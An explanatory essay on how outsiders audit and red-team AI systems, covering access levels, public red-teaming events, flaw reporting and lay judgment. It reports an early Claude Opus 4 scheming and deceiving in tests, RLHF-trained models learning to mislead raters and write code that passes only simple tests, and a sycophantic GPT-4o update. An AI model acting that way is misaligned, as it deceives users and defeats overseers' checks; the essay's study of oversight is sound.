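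| Access | What the reviewer can do | What she could learn about the mild-winter mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | How often the system makes it in the cases she tries |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Whether the system came close to a different conclusion |
| White-box | Inspect the weights and activations, and retrain the model | Whether the model registers the difference between the winters at all |
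| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, documentation and internal test results | Whether the developer rewarded confident summaries, or already knew of the mistake |

A reviewer with black-box access can prove that a system has a failure but can hardly rule one out. If the system makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 requests, a reviewer who tries 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. She would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. A system that writes a million summaries a month would make the same mistake in about 100 of them.

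White-box access lets an auditor search more efficiently, because she can calculate which changes to a question would bring the model closer to failing. She can also look for evidence that a failure will not happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adjusts its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. She could train a simple program to predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't do this, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so cannot act on it. This is better evidence than a list of acceptable answers, but it isn't proof, because the program may have been too simple to find the signal.

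Casper and colleagues support their claims about attacks better than those about interpretability, which they admit is imperfect and still developing. They also acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive with white-box ones on language models, and that the two kinds find different failures.

People can find problems in documents and data that nobody would find in the model itself. Because some widely used training datasets were public, researchers could examine them, and they found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

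Giving auditors deeper access increases the risk that a model or a trade secret will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through a controlled connection, inviting them to work in a secure room at the company, or placing them under legal duties like those of financial auditors. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors visiting nuclear sites. All three arrangements limit the number of reviewers, so very few people will see a company's unreleased weights, even if the company lets anyone question the model.

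So a statement that outsiders have "independently audited" a system means little unless it also says what they could see.

### Two public tests at a hacking conference

Public tests give many people black-box access for a short time. In the largest early test, held in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (2023). The slides in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* record 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42 per cent (the slides give 45 per cent).

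ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024) reported that it was fairly hard to get the chatbots to break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that the most successful methods were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. For instance, a participant who spoke with authority about a subject could get a model to agree with something false. An official who begins her question with "since home visits reduce admissions" might unintentionally do the same. A company's security staff could easily miss this, because no attacker is involved.

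The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) said the event showed that outside testing of AI could work on a large scale. The event produced a lot of data, but the organisers' summary describes general trends rather than repairs to particular models. The published conversations were not labelled with the company whose model was used. Some of the eight models were research models with little safety training, while others had extra filters, so developers could not tell what to fix from an average across them.

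*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 event in which 495 participants tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and wrote 200 flaw reports in two days. A flaw was behaviour outside the model's documented purpose, and the organisers had deliberately overpromised in that documentation. A panel that included the people responsible for OLMo's safety decided which reports justified changing the documentation, and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

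Most reports went back to their authors at the first stage of review. Typically, a participant had found one prompt that produced a harmful answer, but the panel wanted evidence of a systematic fault. Suppose the documentation says that a filter lets through 1 per cent of harmful requests. Somebody who tries 100 harmful requests has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get through, even if the filter works as described. But if they choose 50 requests of one kind in advance and five get through, the documentation is probably wrong about that kind, since this would happen only about once in 7,000 such tests if the 1 per cent figure were right.

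The panel needed a provenance record to tell these cases apart, because it had to know how many requests a participant had tried. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. In several cases the panel checked the data and found that they did not support the report.

The panel also had to change its rules during the event. To keep people from giving up, it introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples, but it received so many similar ones that it withdrew the offer for the most common type after a day. One security engineer complained about both the original rule and the change, but after several conversations with the panel he learned to demonstrate systematic faults and left with $2,350. Participants can become more competent during an event, though in this case it took individual coaching. Shea-Blymyer (2024), in *How I Won DEF CON's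 Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, describes the aim as finding major flaws instead of one-off tricks, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* calls the emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

While processing the reports, the panel discovered that OLMo's filter was set up more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it only told the model to refuse, and the model sometimes answered anyway. Participants had reported the bad answers but couldn't see this setting, so finding the cause took people with inside knowledge.

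Public testing of an AI system may uncover few new problems even when many people take part. Seger and colleagues report that an early OpenAI contest for ChatGPT attracted more than 1,500 submissions but seemed to reveal few safety problems that OpenAI's own testers had not already noticed. The contest did show the company which methods people tried most often.

### Getting a flaw report to someone who can act on it

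Outside these events, a person who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a way to send a report to every company affected. Software security has had most of these measures for years.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight passed information on to other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. A short form encourages people to report but often doesn't ask for details the developer needs, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. To identify the model, many forms asked only for its name.

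The same flaw often affects several companies' models because the companies train them in similar ways. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their system lets a person write one report and choose who receives it. When they released it in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so it is not yet clear whether companies will fix flaws faster.

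Easier reporting will also bring in more bad reports. According to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024), AI companies already receive many reports of problems that do not generalise, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricks a model once. Maintainers of open-source software have had the same trouble with AI-generated reports.

None of these forms would obviously suit the official. She has found a wrong figure in one summary and cannot tell whether the error is isolated or systematic. Her report would be useful mainly when combined with reports from the other authorities, so somebody has to collect them and look for a pattern.

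### Invented references at an AI conference

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them, or 1 per cent. Several reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it, and AI researchers ought to be better than most people at spotting AI-generated mistakes.

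The reviewers were qualified and the errors were easy to confirm, so the most likely explanation is that they did not look up the references. Suppose a paper has 50 references, two of which are invented. A reviewer who checks five at random has a 19 per cent chance of picking at least one invented reference. Three reviewers, each checking five at random, have a 47 per cent chance between them. A program can look up all 50 in a few minutes, so running one makes more sense than adding reviewers.

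GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and it counted only those that its software flagged and its staff confirmed. An invented reference is a sign that the authors did not check everything they submitted, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong, as the conference's organisers pointed out. None of the readers before GPTZero had caught the errors.

### A few people with deeper or earlier access

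Small groups of outsiders can look for problems in an AI system before its release, when the public cannot yet test it. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center access to GPT-4 before its release in 2023 to test it for dangerous abilities. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often in the tests. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it believed later training had largely removed the problem.

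Readers know of Apollo's advice because Anthropic published it. Anderljung and colleagues argue that scrutiny is not independent if the developer chooses and pays the people who do it, decides what they may investigate, controls their access or can stop them from reporting the results. The auditors of Enron, an American energy company, had deep access to its accounts but failed to expose its fraud, partly because they were not independent of its managers. Seger and colleagues warn that an AI company could likewise pick a friendly auditor. Outsiders can also have too little time. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release, whereas new drugs and aircraft can be tested for several years.

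Legislators can require audits, but how much the public learns from them depends heavily on the wording of the law. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for bias and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these summaries, and they found 18. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it lets them decide whether their tools are covered. As a result, an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules.

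A team of ten specialists with access to a model's weights can investigate a suspected fault thoroughly, but it has to decide in advance which faults to look for. It can therefore miss faults that turn up when a million users ask the model about a much wider range of subjects, although those users cannot investigate the faults thoroughly themselves.

### Whether lay people can judge a capable system

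Public scrutiny depends on people recognising bad answers. Developers depend on this too, because they often train models on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters cannot distinguish a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one, the training rewards both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were right. After the training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 for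 the programming problems.

The models had become better at defending wrong answers, though nobody had set out to train them to mislead. On the texts, they selected or made up supporting evidence and kept their arguments consistent. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

These were small models by today's standards, and the judges were short of time, so the figures do not apply to current systems. But the mechanism has since appeared in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group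 of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

This case supports both sides of the "many eyes" argument. Individual users' approval helped cause the fault, but users also complained about it publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Users noticed the fault because flattery becomes obvious when people compare their conversations, but a false figure about hospital admissions would not. OpenAI could act quickly because it hosted the model, and it could not have withdrawn an update that people had downloaded.

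Later experiments on persuasion give further reason to doubt lay judgment. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people answer quiz questions while a language model or a paid human tried to talk them into a particular answer (*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, 2025). The model was more persuasive than the humans, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one, and people's scores rose or fell accordingly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their statements less accurate (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). If a system becomes able to persuade most people of its wrong answers, adding more people will help only when they search for evidence instead of voting.

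Lay judges do better when someone argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models a text and had them defend opposing answers to a question about it. The models could quote passages, and a program verified the quotations. People who could not read the text chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after following the debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. This is close to Goldman's advice that a novice should watch how rival experts answer each other. But each question had a correct answer in the text, and one model was always defending it. If two systems both overlooked the mild winter, their debate would not alert the official to it.

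### Harms that experts do not look for

The public can do more than judge whether an answer is correct. Matias and Price (2025), in *How Public Involvement Can Improve the Science of AI*, argue that people affected by a system know things about its effects that researchers don't, and so should help design its evaluation. For example, they can suggest what to measure, propose explanations for a result, or help interpret it.

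Families who received home visits might say that the visitors told them to ring a nurse before going to hospital. Admissions could then fall without anyone becoming healthier, and some sick children might have arrived too late. The epidemiologist who worried about the weather may never have thought of this, since it does not appear in the admissions data. Once a parent mentions it, the epidemiologist can look for it in the records of telephone calls.

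Matias and Price draw on case studies and their own experience of evaluating AI in areas such as policing and social media, but they do not measure how many more harms researchers find with public help. They also discuss the usual objections, including that personal experience may be unreliable or may not generalise. These objections are better reasons to test what people report than to avoid asking them. The argument also avoids the problem that Wen and colleagues found, because a parent can describe what happened to her family without judging whether an AI system's reasoning is sound.

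### AI systems as assistants to reviewers

AI systems may also help people check more than they could alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It found more bugs than the company's paid code reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. An assistant that listed possible faults in the evaluation might similarly help the official, as long as she could get each one checked.

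AI assistance can also improve peer reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, describe a trial with more than 20,000 reviews for ICLR, another large AI conference. An AI system read a random selection of the reviews and suggested how to make vague or mistaken comments more useful. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 per cent changed their reviews. Reviewers still read the papers and decided what to write. The trial did not measure whether they found more errors in the papers.

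The main danger is that the assistant may miss the same errors as the system under review. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of several hundred models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

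If two AI checkers each miss 20 per cent of the errors in a summary, and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of the errors get past both. If the second checker misses 60 per cent of the errors that the first one missed, 12 per cent get past both. An official who received two clean reports could not tell from them which case applied.

An assistant can also be misled by the text it is assessing. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) uses 4,281 reports of software flaws to study how language models misjudge severity, which busy maintainers use to decide which report to read first. An agency that tests its staff on answers with known errors could give the assistant the same answers and count the errors that the staff and the assistant both miss.
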